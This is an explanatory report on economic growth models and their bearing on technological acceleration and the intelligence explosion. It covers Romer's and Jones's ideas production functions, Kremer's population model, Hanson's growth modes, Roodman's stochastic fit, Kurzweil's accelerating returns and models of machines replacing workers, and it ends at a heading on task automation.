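# Economic Models of the Intelligence Explosion and of General Technological Acceleration

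## Growth models and two different claims about acceleration

Economists study technological acceleration with growth models, which are sets of equations that link an economy's output to its labour, machines and knowledge. In some of these models, growth can speed up sharply. An intelligence explosion is a narrower idea: a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the cognitive ability of machines, in which artificial intelligence (AI) does part or all of the research that produces better AI. An economy could grow very fast without any machine smarter than a person, and much smarter machines might not change economic growth much. People often use the word "singularity" for both sharply accelerating growth and an intelligence explosion, which makes the two easy to confuse.

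Income per person in the United States has grown steadily for 150 years, at about 2 per cent a year, as Jones (2021) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. At that rate it doubles every 35 years. A model in which growth accelerates also has to fit this long period of steady growth.

### Output, capital and technology

A production function is a formula that gives output from inputs. A common one is

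Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is technology. The exponent α is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one per cent change in another. If α is one third, then 1 per cent more capital gives about a third of a per cent more output, and doubling the capital stock while everything else stays put raises output by only 26 per cent. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output.

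The technology term, A, multiplies everything else in the production function. Nobody can observe it directly, so economists estimate how much of output comes from capital and labour and treat the remainder, called total factor productivity, as technology.

Capital comes from output that people do not consume. If people save a share s of output and a share δ of the capital stock wears out each year, then

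dK/dt = sY − δK

where dK/dt is the change in capital per unit of time. Suppose A and L never change. Each new machine then adds less output than the one before, because the same number of workers has to spread itself over more machines. Wear, though, grows in step with the number of machines. At some point all saving goes into repairs and growth stops. Saving alone therefore cannot keep incomes rising for 150 years, and A has to rise too.

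Technology also differs from the other inputs because it is nonrival, meaning that any number of factories can use the same design at once, while only one worker at a time can use a given machine. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gives an example with disk drives. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. A second identical factory with another 100 workers would double the storage produced, with no new design work. If the firm had also doubled the engineering time and got a 30-megabyte drive for it, it would have doubled every input and tripled the storage produced. Economists call this more-than-proportional gain increasing returns to scale, and nearly every model of runaway growth relies on some version of it.

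### Where better technology comes from

If technology drives growth, a model needs an equation for technology. Economists call it the ideas production function:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

R is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work: at λ = 1 twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and below 1 they make less than that, since some of them chase the same discovery. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder. Dividing both sides by A shows its role more clearly, because the left side becomes the growth rate of technology:

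(dA/dt)/A = R^λ · A^(−β)

When β is above zero, each proportional improvement takes more effort than the last, so a fixed team of researchers achieves a smaller percentage gain every year. When β is zero, the percentage gain stays the same. When β is below zero, research gets easier as technology advances, and the percentage gain rises.

Romer's model is the case λ = 1 and β = 0. Romer measures research effort as human capital, roughly years of education and training, but this makes no difference to the algebra. Romer reasons that an engineer today is more productive than an equally educated engineer of a century ago because today's engineer can draw on everything discovered in between. Romer assumes this productivity is exactly proportional to A, so a constant research workforce produces exponential growth at a constant rate forever.

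The result depends heavily on exact proportionality, and Romer acknowledged this, writing that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He treated whether research opportunities are running out as an empirical question that theory could not settle. He chose the proportional form partly because it simplified the algebra and partly because recent history showed no evidence that opportunities were diminishing.

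Five years later Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the evidence did contradict models of this type. If β is zero, doubling the number of researchers should permanently double the growth rate. The number of researchers in rich countries had risen greatly, but growth rates there had not risen with it. Data that Jones collected in the later review show the same mismatch in the United States from the 1930s on, with productivity growth flat or falling while research effort rose.

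Jones's repair was to let β be greater than zero. It looks like a small change, but it alters what growth depends on. For technology to grow at a constant rate, R^λ · A^(−β) has to stay constant, so research effort must rise just fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty:

growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of R) / β

With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, technology settles into growth of 2 per cent a year if research effort grows by 1 per cent a year. If the research workforce stops growing, technology still improves, but its growth rate falls towards zero. Constant growth therefore requires ever more researchers in Jones's model, whereas a constant number was enough in Romer's. In the long run, more researchers can only come from a larger population. Economists call Jones's version semi-endogenous growth.

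AI interests people who work with this equation because human populations grow slowly, while a firm that could run a researcher as software could make another copy whenever it had the hardware. Jones therefore lists AI among the developments that could raise growth rather than let it fade. The same equation can also describe AI research on its own. A then stands for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of AI capability. T stands for computing power and C for capability. β need not be the same for AI software as for the whole economy, and estimates of it vary widely.

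### One equation, four futures

The effect of β shows up best with numbers. Hold research effort fixed, so that R^λ is always 0.02, and let A equal 1 at the start:

dA/dt = 0.02 · A^(1−β)

In all four cases below, technology begins by growing at 2 per cent a year. Nothing differs except β.

| β | Path of A after t years | A at year 50 | A at year 100 | Growth rate at year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
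| 1 | 1 + 0.02t | 2 | 3 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.01t)² | 2.25 | 4 | 1% |
| 0 | e^(0.02t) | 2.7 | 7.4 | 2% |
| −1 | 1/(1 − 0.02t) | infinite | none | none |

At β = 1, technology grows by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls. At β = 0.5, it grows somewhat faster, but its percentage growth rate still falls. At β = 0, growth is exponential, so the percentage rate stays constant.

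At β = −1 technology takes 25 years to double, then 12.5 years to double again, then a little over 6. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and an endless series of such doublings fits inside 50 years. Growth whose percentage rate keeps rising is superexponential. When it also reaches infinity at a finite date, as here, it is hyperbolic, and the date is a finite-time singularity. (Some superexponential growth never gets to a singularity at all; it just keeps getting faster.)

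Small departures of β from zero take a long time to matter. With β = −0.1, the equation also has a singularity, but in year 500. At year 100, technology stands at 9.3, compared with 7.4 in the exponential case, and someone with noisy data on the first century might well be unable to distinguish the two cases.

### What the infinity means

No economy will ever produce an infinite amount of anything, so one response is to reject every equation that contains a singularity. Sandberg's 2010 survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a proposal of this kind by the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen. They required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and that it not have started from zero at a finite date in the past. The second condition also excludes positive β. In the β = 0.5 case, for example, technology would have been zero 100 years before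 the start. Only β = 0 meets both conditions, so on this argument knowledge can only grow exponentially.

Sandberg objects that a simplified model doesn't have to hold for all time, and this seems right. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities. Physicists take these as marks of where the theories stop applying, but still use the theories for planets and stars. An equation with a singularity at year 50 might likewise describe the first 40 years well. Before year 50, some factor that the equation leaves out, such as energy or construction time, would become important and change the path.

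World population is a case where this has already happened. Several authors fitted it to a hyperbolic curve, which described it fairly well for centuries. The title of a 1960 article by Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors gave the date of "Doomsday" as Friday 13 November 2026, but population left the curve around 1970. A singularity in a growth model suggests that, if the model is roughly right up to that point, some large change of regime comes before the date, but it gives no information about what comes after.

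### Two claims and one word

The claim that technology will speed up economic growth is about output, Y. It covers faster growth from any cause, including better energy, cheaper robots or more scientists, and isn't specifically about intelligence.

The other claim goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and those could design better ones again. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. This claim is about C and does not involve output, wages or capital.

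The β example shows a gap in the argument. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, the second improves on that by 5 per cent, the third by 2.5 per cent, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better machine, as Good said, yet none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good's premises establish that a feedback loop exists, but whether it explodes depends on how fast the returns shrink and how long each round takes, which the premises don't specify.

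"Singularity" became the common name for both claims, and for several other things besides. Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature:

| Meaning | What happens | Who Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of technology | Gary Flake |
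| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates an intelligence greater than human | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vernor Vinge |
| Phase transition | New forms of organisation arise, perhaps with successors to humanity | Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen and others |
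| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down | Theodore Modis and others |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress reaches infinity in finite time | Few, if any |

Accelerating change belongs to the claim about growth, and the intelligence explosion is Good's claim. The inflexion point is nearly the opposite of both, since it is the moment when acceleration ends. Infinite progress is the only meaning that corresponds to a mathematical singularity, and hardly anyone defends it. Sandberg complains that critics dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they take "singularity" in this sense.

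The two claims have been confused since the word "singularity" was first applied to technology. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever-accelerating technology and an approaching "singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* discusses this remark and notes that von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it people would merely get "a glut of technical riches".

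### How each can happen without the other

Growth without an intelligence explosion is the easier case to construct. If robots no smarter than people could do every job a worker does, including building robots, labour would no longer limit output. The production function would become Y = AK, even if the robots never improved. If each robot produced output worth 60 per cent of its own cost every year, and people reinvested half of that, the stock of robots and output would both grow by 30 per cent a year, ignoring wear. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review many models of this type and conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions.

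Growth models give much less support to the claim that automating research alone would make economic growth accelerate without limit. The growth rate could stay bounded even though machines would be improving machines. One reason is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. Suppose output depends equally on two tasks with σ = 0.5, so that neither can easily replace the other. AI does one of them and people do the other. If AI gets a million times better at its task and people get no better at theirs, output roughly doubles and then stays there, because the human task has become a bottleneck. An intelligence explosion in the full sense of Good's argument could therefore appear in the growth statistics as a one-off rise.

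This second separation, between fast progress in AI and fast economic growth, may not last. Machines that can do all human work seem possible in principle, and Trammell and Korinek note that automated research would bring them sooner. Fast growth could then follow some years after fast progress in AI. But that further step depends on its own conditions, and a model of AI research does not show that it would happen.

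"Explosive growth" also has two meanings, one about the speed of growth and the other about the shape of its path, and authors do not always say which they are using. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use it in the first sense, for growth about ten times faster than rich countries have now. Their precise test is that world output in some year is more than 30 per cent above its highest level in any earlier year, so a recovery from a crash does not count. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use it in the second sense, for superexponential growth, which in practice usually means hyperbolic growth. An earlier version of the review by Trammell and Korinek divides this second sense into a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every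 date, and a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time.

Growth in the robot example above is explosive by the test of speed, but its shape is exponential. The β = −0.1 equation is hyperbolic from the first day, yet its growth rate does not reach 30 per cent until after year 460.

Sandberg's survey found many models of fast growth but few of an intelligence explosion. There are now roughly five views of how the two relate. Some economists start from history and expect AI to speed up growth again, as farming and industry did. Other economists expect growth to jump when machines can replace workers, because investment could then increase labour as it now increases capital. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that Good's claim needs its own model, since models of an economic speedup leave out what happens when smarter minds design still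 smarter ones. Davidson and colleagues think standard growth theory can model this feedback once it includes the loops through which better technology and higher output both speed up research. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggest that growth may depend on whatever is essential and hard to improve, however good machines become at everything else.

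## The view that AI would be one more speedup in a long series

Growth has been steady at 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a small part of economic history. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while humanity's earliest doublings perhaps took millennia. Growth rose sharply at least twice, once with farming and once with industry, and hardly anyone predicted either change. On this view, AI would raise growth again. The argument doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence, because the historical record shows that growth sped up after farming and industry began, whatever the explanation.

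Four kinds of model formalize this idea, and they predict different sizes for the next speedup. The speedup might smoothly continue an old growth curve, jump to an economy that doubles in weeks, or add less than one percentage point to growth after decades of delay.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the long acceleration by assuming that more people have more ideas and that better technology lets the land feed more people.

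Suppose the amount of land never changes. Output is then

Y = A · L^α

where L is the population, all of whom work. Income per person, Y/L, falls as population rises, because more people share the same land. Kremer follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below, so income always returns to the same level. Population then depends only on technology:

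L is proportional to A^(1/(1−α))

Kremer puts land's share of output, 1 − α, at about a third. Population therefore rises with the cube of technology, A, so doubling A lets the land support eight times as many people.

For ideas, Kremer gives each person the same chance g of inventing something:

(dA/dt)/A = g · L

This is Romer's equation with the whole population as the research workforce. A constant workforce gave exponential growth in Romer's model, but here the workforce grows whenever technology does. Combining the two equations gives

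(dL/dt)/L = g · L / (1−α)

The growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, so growth is hyperbolic, as in the case of β = −1. It stays hyperbolic even if ideas get harder to find, because the rising number of inventors more than makes up for the rising difficulty. With β = 1, for example, the growth rate is proportional to L^(2/3).

Kremer compared this with estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Population growth averaged less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037 per cent from then until the year 1, and 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600. Across 37 periods, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, this relationship should not have appeared.

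He also found something close to a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island off from one another. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most land and so presumably the most people at the start, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, then Australia, then Tasmania, whose people lacked the boomerang and fire-making. Everyone on Flinders Island had died out. The probability of this order arising by chance is 1 in 120. But five cases are too few to separate the effect of population from other advantages of a large area, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also predicted only about a sixth of the Americas' actual population density.

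The pattern broke around 1970. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to Roodman's account of his work, written for his employer, the funder Open Philanthropy. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) puts the population at about 8.3 billion. On Kremer's fitted line, a population of that size would grow by more than 4 per cent a year, but the real figure is about 1 per cent. The size of the population stayed close to the old curve for longer than its growth rate did. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster's equation gave fairly accurate projections until about 1993.

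Kremer argues that hyperbolic growth ended because people got rich, well before they ran out of food or space. Population can only grow so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, income starts to rise above subsistence. At first richer people have more surviving children, but beyond some level of income they choose to have fewer. Kremer already knew of the slowdown when he wrote, so his model explains it only after the fact.

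After the break, higher output no longer produced more inventors. If β is above zero, Kremer's model then settles into the constant growth that Jones described. The model can therefore account for both the long acceleration and the steady modern period.

AI might restore the missing link, and a model of Roodman's shows how much this could matter. Output in it depends on technology, machines, people and skills (H):

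Y = A · K^0.3 · L^0.3 · H^0.3

Part of output goes back into each of the four. If machines, people and skills all grow in step with output, Y is proportional to A^10. Research spending is a share of output, so it is also proportional to A^10, and growth is hyperbolic for any β below 10. Roodman estimates from American data since 1930 that β is about 4. If population is held fixed, Y is proportional only to A^2.5, and with β at 4 growth slows down.

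So the same β gives explosive growth when output can produce more workers and slowing growth when it can't. Machines that could do all human work, including research, would let output increase the supply of labour again, because firms can buy machines with output even if families don't have more children. This is the best theoretical reason to treat AI as a return to the older pattern. But the condition is demanding, and a machine that does only half of people's jobs would not meet it.

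### Growth in steps

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, interprets the same history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls growth modes, with jumps between them. He took a series of world output by the economic historian Brad DeLong, replaced its oldest population figures, and fitted a combination of exponential curves to the resulting 54 data points.

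To join two modes with outputs x and y, Hanson used the formula

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is large, total output follows whichever mode is bigger, so the switch is abrupt. When a is close to zero, growth shifts gradually from the old rate to the new one. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and a = 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson suggests that the first transition was abrupt because farmers competed with hunters for land, and that the second was more gradual because farming and industry helped each other.

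| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speedup over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times |

The first row is based on fossils and isn't part of the fit. The three economic modes had an average error of 1.7 per cent, while a single hyperbola had an error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004.

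Hanson bases his forecast on the factors in the last column. If another mode arrives and is faster by one of these factors, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In one illustration, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before. The date is much less certain than the speed. One way of counting how long modes last puts the next transition in 2067 or 2075, while another puts it in 1976 or 1996, years that passed without one.

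He tested the method by using only data up to 1900. The model still gave an industrial doubling time of 6.4 years, but it put the change to industry 40 years later. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, while actual output grew 37-fold.

Later data show slower growth than the formula implies for a transition with its midpoint in 2020. At the midpoint, the formula gives a growth rate halfway between the old rate and the new one, which implies growth of a little over 5 per cent a year in the two decades before. World output actually grew by about 3.7 per cent a year. Part of the gap may arise because DeLong's series includes a large allowance for new and better goods. Even so, output in the industrial mode has not come close to doubling every 6.3 years, the figure used as the starting point for the forecast of doubling times measured in weeks.

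In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson also proposes that each new mode begins once the previous one has brought the economy to a large enough scale. Before then, the new mode may already exist as a small sector growing at its own fast rate. The number of scientific journals, for example, was doubling every 15 years from about 1750, when world output took a century to double. Hanson's candidate for a sector that could become the next mode was computer hardware, which had doubled every year or two for decades.

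### Steam, electricity and computing

Most economists who compare AI with past technology compare it with steam, electricity and computing, which were much smaller events than the arrival of farming. They call these general-purpose technologies, meaning that many industries use them, they keep improving, and they lead to further inventions in the industries that adopt them.

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg modelled this last property in 1995. A better steam engine makes it worthwhile for a textile firm to design new looms around it. More steam-driven looms increase demand for engines, which gives the engine maker a reason to improve its engines again. This feedback loop is slow. Neither firm earns the full value of its inventions to the other, so both invest too little, and each has reason to wait for the other to move first.

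Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg added the delay in a 1998 model. A new general-purpose technology is of little use until firms have developed enough components to go with it. People leave production to develop them, so output stagnates or falls for a while. Once enough components exist, firms switch to the new technology and growth rises. Then the gains run out, and growth drops back until the next general-purpose technology appears.

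The delay can last decades. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830, and about 0.4 percentage points a year at its peak between 1850 and 1870. The delay was shorter for computers. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the American policy institute FAI, notes that the information technologies of the 1970s and 1980s had little apparent effect on output trends until the 1990s at the earliest.

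Some of the delay may come from how productivity is measured. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in 2021 that firms adopting such a technology invest heavily in training, new software and reorganisation, and that statisticians count much of this investment as a cost. Measured productivity is therefore too low in the early years and too high later, when the investment pays off. They call this pattern a J-curve.

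The rise in growth is also bounded. Suppose a technology eventually makes every firm 50 per cent more productive, and that adoption takes 40 years. It adds about one percentage point to annual growth over those 40 years and nothing afterwards, because each firm can switch from water power to steam only once. The technology raises the level of A but does not change its long-run growth rate.

A steady supply of such technologies can keep growth going, but growth accelerates only if they arrive more often or have larger effects. The American record suggests that neither has happened. Electricity and computing both spread during the 150 years in which income per person grew at about 2 per cent a year. If AI is similar to these technologies, we would expect it to help keep growth at 2 per cent. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has made roughly this prediction, according to FAI.

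### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks that such technologies do arrive faster and faster. Under his "law of accelerating returns," people use the products of one stage of technology to create the next. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, and another replaces it.

Sandberg sets out the equations behind this. In the simplest version, knowledge improves technology and technology adds to knowledge, each in proportion to the other, which gives only exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds computing power. In this report's letters, with c a constant,

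dA/dt = c · T · A

and T grows exponentially at a rate h. The growth rate of technology is c · T, so it grows exponentially too. The solution is a double exponential, an exponential with another exponential in its exponent:

A = A₀ · exp[(c · T₀ / h) · (e^(ht) − 1)]

where A₀ and T₀ are the starting values. Growth gets faster forever but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

All of the acceleration comes from the assumption about T, because the equation is Romer's when computing power is constant. Kurzweil assumes the rise in computing power rather than explaining it within the model, and Sandberg objects that there is no clear reason to do this. A richer and more knowledgeable society would presumably build more computers. If T depended on A in that way, even weakly, the model would have a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil tentatively rules out growth faster than a double exponential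 because he finds infinite information implausible.

The assumption may also understate the growth of computing. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* finds that, over a long enough span, every relevant measure of hardware performance seems to have improved faster than exponentially.

The link from computing to economic growth is the weaker part. If T doubles every two years and c stays constant, a growth rate of 2 per cent becomes 64 per cent within a decade. Computing power has grown at roughly that pace for much longer than a decade, and economic growth hasn't followed. Kurzweil made few numerical forecasts for the economy, but a 2001 essay implied that American growth would exceed 3.5 per cent a year from then on. FAI checked this for 2002 to 2024 and found growth that high only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

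Kurzweil answers that the statistics leave out most of the benefit. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful than a computer that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology bought for $3.1 million in 1963, but the statistics count it as a few hundred dollars. That may be a good account of how much better off people are, but it doesn't make the forecast right, because the forecast was about measured output. FAI favors the simpler explanation that each further improvement in computing is worth less to people than the one before.

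### Forecasting from past speedups

Psychologists distinguish an inside view, a prediction based on the details of a case, from an outside view, a prediction based on how similar cases turned out. Hanson argues for the outside view on the grounds that the inside view would have failed at each earlier transition. In 1700, the economy had been doubling about every 900 years. Nothing in a careful observer's experience suggested that it would soon double every 15 years, and anyone who predicted this would have seemed ridiculous. A forecast that the economy will double in weeks seems ridiculous now, but Hanson thinks that is weak evidence against it.

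That is a good reason not to dismiss the forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is right. Hanson has only two transitions between economic modes, or three if the change from brain growth to hunting counts. The result also depends heavily on the choice of fit. An alternative in the same paper adds four exponential curves together, and its average error is 1.8 per cent, almost the same as before. But its modes are different, and the next doubling time could be anything from 0.05 to 4 years. Hanson is more cautious in the abstract of another version, where he says the data only "weakly" suggest a doubling time measured in days.

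Roodman's paper is the most careful statistical attempt at an outside view. His equation for world output is

(dY/dt)/Y = s · Y^B + δ + random shocks

where s reflects how much people invest and how well they do it, and δ stands for wear and loss. B is the elasticity that matters. At zero, growth doesn't depend on the size of the economy, and above zero larger economies grow faster. The shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. They carry forward in the model, so a wheel invented a thousand years early would speed up everything after it.

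Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from data covering 10,000 BC to 2019, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. He then simulated 10,000 possible histories. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these, a close fit for such a short equation. The model makes infinite output practically certain, with a median date of 2047 and a margin of 16 years either way, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make it merely possible.

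Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite, and takes the prediction as a sign that the economy is less stable than standard theory suggests. Growth could surge, with AI as the most plausible cause, or it could collapse. When he included natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a crash.

Roodman refitted his model at each date using only earlier data, and compared its forecast with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, while the four most recent results, all since 1990, were low in the forecast range. These clustered misses suggest that the industrial revolution was a real break, as Hanson's modes imply, rather than part of a smooth curve. The model also overstates current growth. A hyperbola with B = 0.55 that is 28 years from its singularity should already be growing at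 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 per cent a year, which is nearly twice the actual rate of recent decades.

All of these fits depend on ancient figures that are partly guesswork. DeLong (2026), in *The Practice & Scope of Economic History*, introduces long-run figures to students as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses". Two of the population figures behind Hanson's hunting mode look especially doubtful. The first, 10,000 people in two million BC, comes from genetic evidence. Roodman points out that such evidence gives only the number of people who left descendants, and many others may have been alive. The second is half a million people in about 750,000 BC. Its source multiplied an area by a population density, but Roodman found that the correct product is 9.65 million.

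Errors in the historical data don't necessarily create a false appearance of acceleration. Kremer argues that random errors would tend to hide acceleration, because an underestimate at one date makes the next period's growth look too fast. Roodman scaled the oldest output figures up and down by a factor of nearly three, with smaller changes for later dates, and the median explosion year stayed between 2043 and 2050. A bias shared across the estimates is harder to rule out. Output figures from before modern times are mostly population estimates multiplied by an income near subsistence, so they add little independent evidence. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeller doubted that elaborate mathematics gives more insight than verbal debate when "the data are so bad".

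Better data would not settle which past events AI resembles. A comparison with electricity implies that growth stays near 2 per cent, while a comparison with farming implies an economy that doubles in weeks. Even people who use the same list of events can reach different conclusions. The physicist Theodore Modis collected turning points in the history of life and technology and concluded that change was about to slow down. Kurzweil replotted the same points and concluded that the pace was doubling every decade. Sandberg adds that people remember recent events better, so almost any such list seems to show acceleration.

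AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether the long acceleration or the recent stagnation is the better guide to future growth. The record alone probably can't settle this. Farming and industry changed how the whole economy grew, and electricity did not, so a forecaster has to ask whether AI could change it too. Answering that means returning to the inside view and considering how AI works. Hanson himself does this when he goes on to model machines that replace workers.

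### The same minds throughout

In all four kinds of model, the minds that do the research stay the same. Kremer gives g, the chance that a person invents something, the same value from *Homo erectus* to 1990. He mentions biological evolution only as a possible reason why population grew faster before 200 BC than his line predicts. Hanson's series does include growing brains, but only as a stage before the human economy began, when a doubling took 34 million years. In the models of general-purpose technologies, people get better engines and computers but don't become smarter. Kurzweil's equation lets computing power speed up discovery, but has no term for how intelligently people or programs use it. Yudkowsky replies to the outside view that human brains have hardly changed since before farming began, so the speedups that came with farming and industry can't show what happens to growth when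 the minds themselves improve.

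## The view that growth jumps when machines replace workers

Firms can build more machines whenever it is profitable, but they can't build more workers. Many economists who model AI think this difference keeps growth slow, and that growth would rise sharply if machines could do workers' jobs. The machines would only have to be about as good as the workers they replaced, rather than smarter than people, and cheap enough to copy in large numbers.

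### Output in proportion to capital

The argument starts from the usual production function:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

As long as the number of workers is fixed, doubling the stock of machines falls far short of doubling output. Now suppose that some machines can do everything a worker does. Firms can spend part of their capital on ordinary equipment and the rest on machine workers. If they keep the two in a fixed ratio, both grow in step with K. Once machine workers far outnumber human ones, L is proportional to K as well, so

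Y = A · K^α · K^(1−α) = A · K

Here A includes a constant that depends on how much work each machine does, and it now stands for output per unit of capital. Doubling capital also doubles the workforce, so output doubles.

As before, capital grows by saving minus wear, sY − δK. Substituting A · K for Y and dividing by K gives

growth rate = s · A − δ

If people save 25 per cent of output and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, annual output of 0.5 per unit of capital makes the economy grow 7.5 per cent a year and double about every nine years. With output of 2 per unit, it grows 45 per cent a year and doubles about every 18 months. The United States now produces roughly 0.4 per unit of capital, so the slower growth rate requires a ratio only slightly above today's. The faster rate requires machine workers that are very cheap for what they produce.

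Saving alone can sustain this growth forever, and growth accelerates if technology also improves. If A starts at 0.5 and rises by 2 per cent a year, output growth rises from 9.5 per cent a year to 22 per cent after 35 years and 47 per cent after 70. Aghion and colleagues class this as a Type I explosion, the kind in which output never reaches infinity.

Growth can jump even if machines are imperfect replacements for workers. According to Trammell and Korinek, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is at most 1 today, which makes workers essential. If AI pushed it above 1, accumulating capital could keep output growing without more workers, provided that people saved enough.

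The change also does not require a sudden breakthrough in AI. Suppose a machine that can do any job already exists but costs ten times as much a year as a worker. If wages rise by 2 per cent a year and the machine's cost stays fixed, it becomes worth building after about 115 years. If its cost also halves every ten years, this takes about 26 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will probably come eventually if it is possible at any price, because rising wages will make it profitable.

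### Hanson's machine workers

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* explains how machines could replace labour even though they have mostly raised wages for two centuries. A computer competes with the person whose job it could do, but it makes everyone else's job more valuable, because each job is worth more when people or machines do the others well. While computers do few jobs, the second effect dominates and wages rise. Once they do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices.

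In the simplest version of the model, Hanson's example amounts to

Y = A · L^0.25 · K^0.5 · T^0.02

where L counts human and machine workers together, T is the computers that people use as tools, and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. This is a cautious assumption, since economists usually expect output to double at least.

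General technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 per cent, and computer prices halve every two years. At first machine workers are too expensive for anyone to build, and the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year, doubling every 16 years. Once prices fall far enough, firms build as many machine workers as they can use. Growth then rises to 45 per cent a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

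Two things cause the jump. While workers are human, cheaper computers affect output only through the exponent of 0.02. Once machines replace workers, cheaper computers also make labour cheaper, so the exponent rises to 0.27. Reinvestment also magnifies each improvement more, by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.5 − 0.27), or about 4.3, compared with about 2.1 when workers are human.

These results are sensitive to the exponents. Raising all of them by a fifth brings the doubling time below six months. If people insist on human service in some jobs, so that a fifth of labour's original share stays human, the economy doubles every 27 months.

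Technological progress does not speed up in this calculation. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience of production. In that version, cutting the human share of output from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth keeps accelerating and never settles at a steady rate. He set this version aside because he wanted conservative estimates that nobody could attribute to a peculiar model.

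The sudden switch to machine workers is a simplification. In a second model, people have a larger advantage over computers in some jobs than in others, and computers first take over the jobs where that advantage is smallest. Suppose jobs are ranked by this advantage, and it is three times as large three quarters of the way up the ranking as it is one quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years. People could still grow richer as wages fell, but only if they owned enough of the capital.

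### Automation one task at a time

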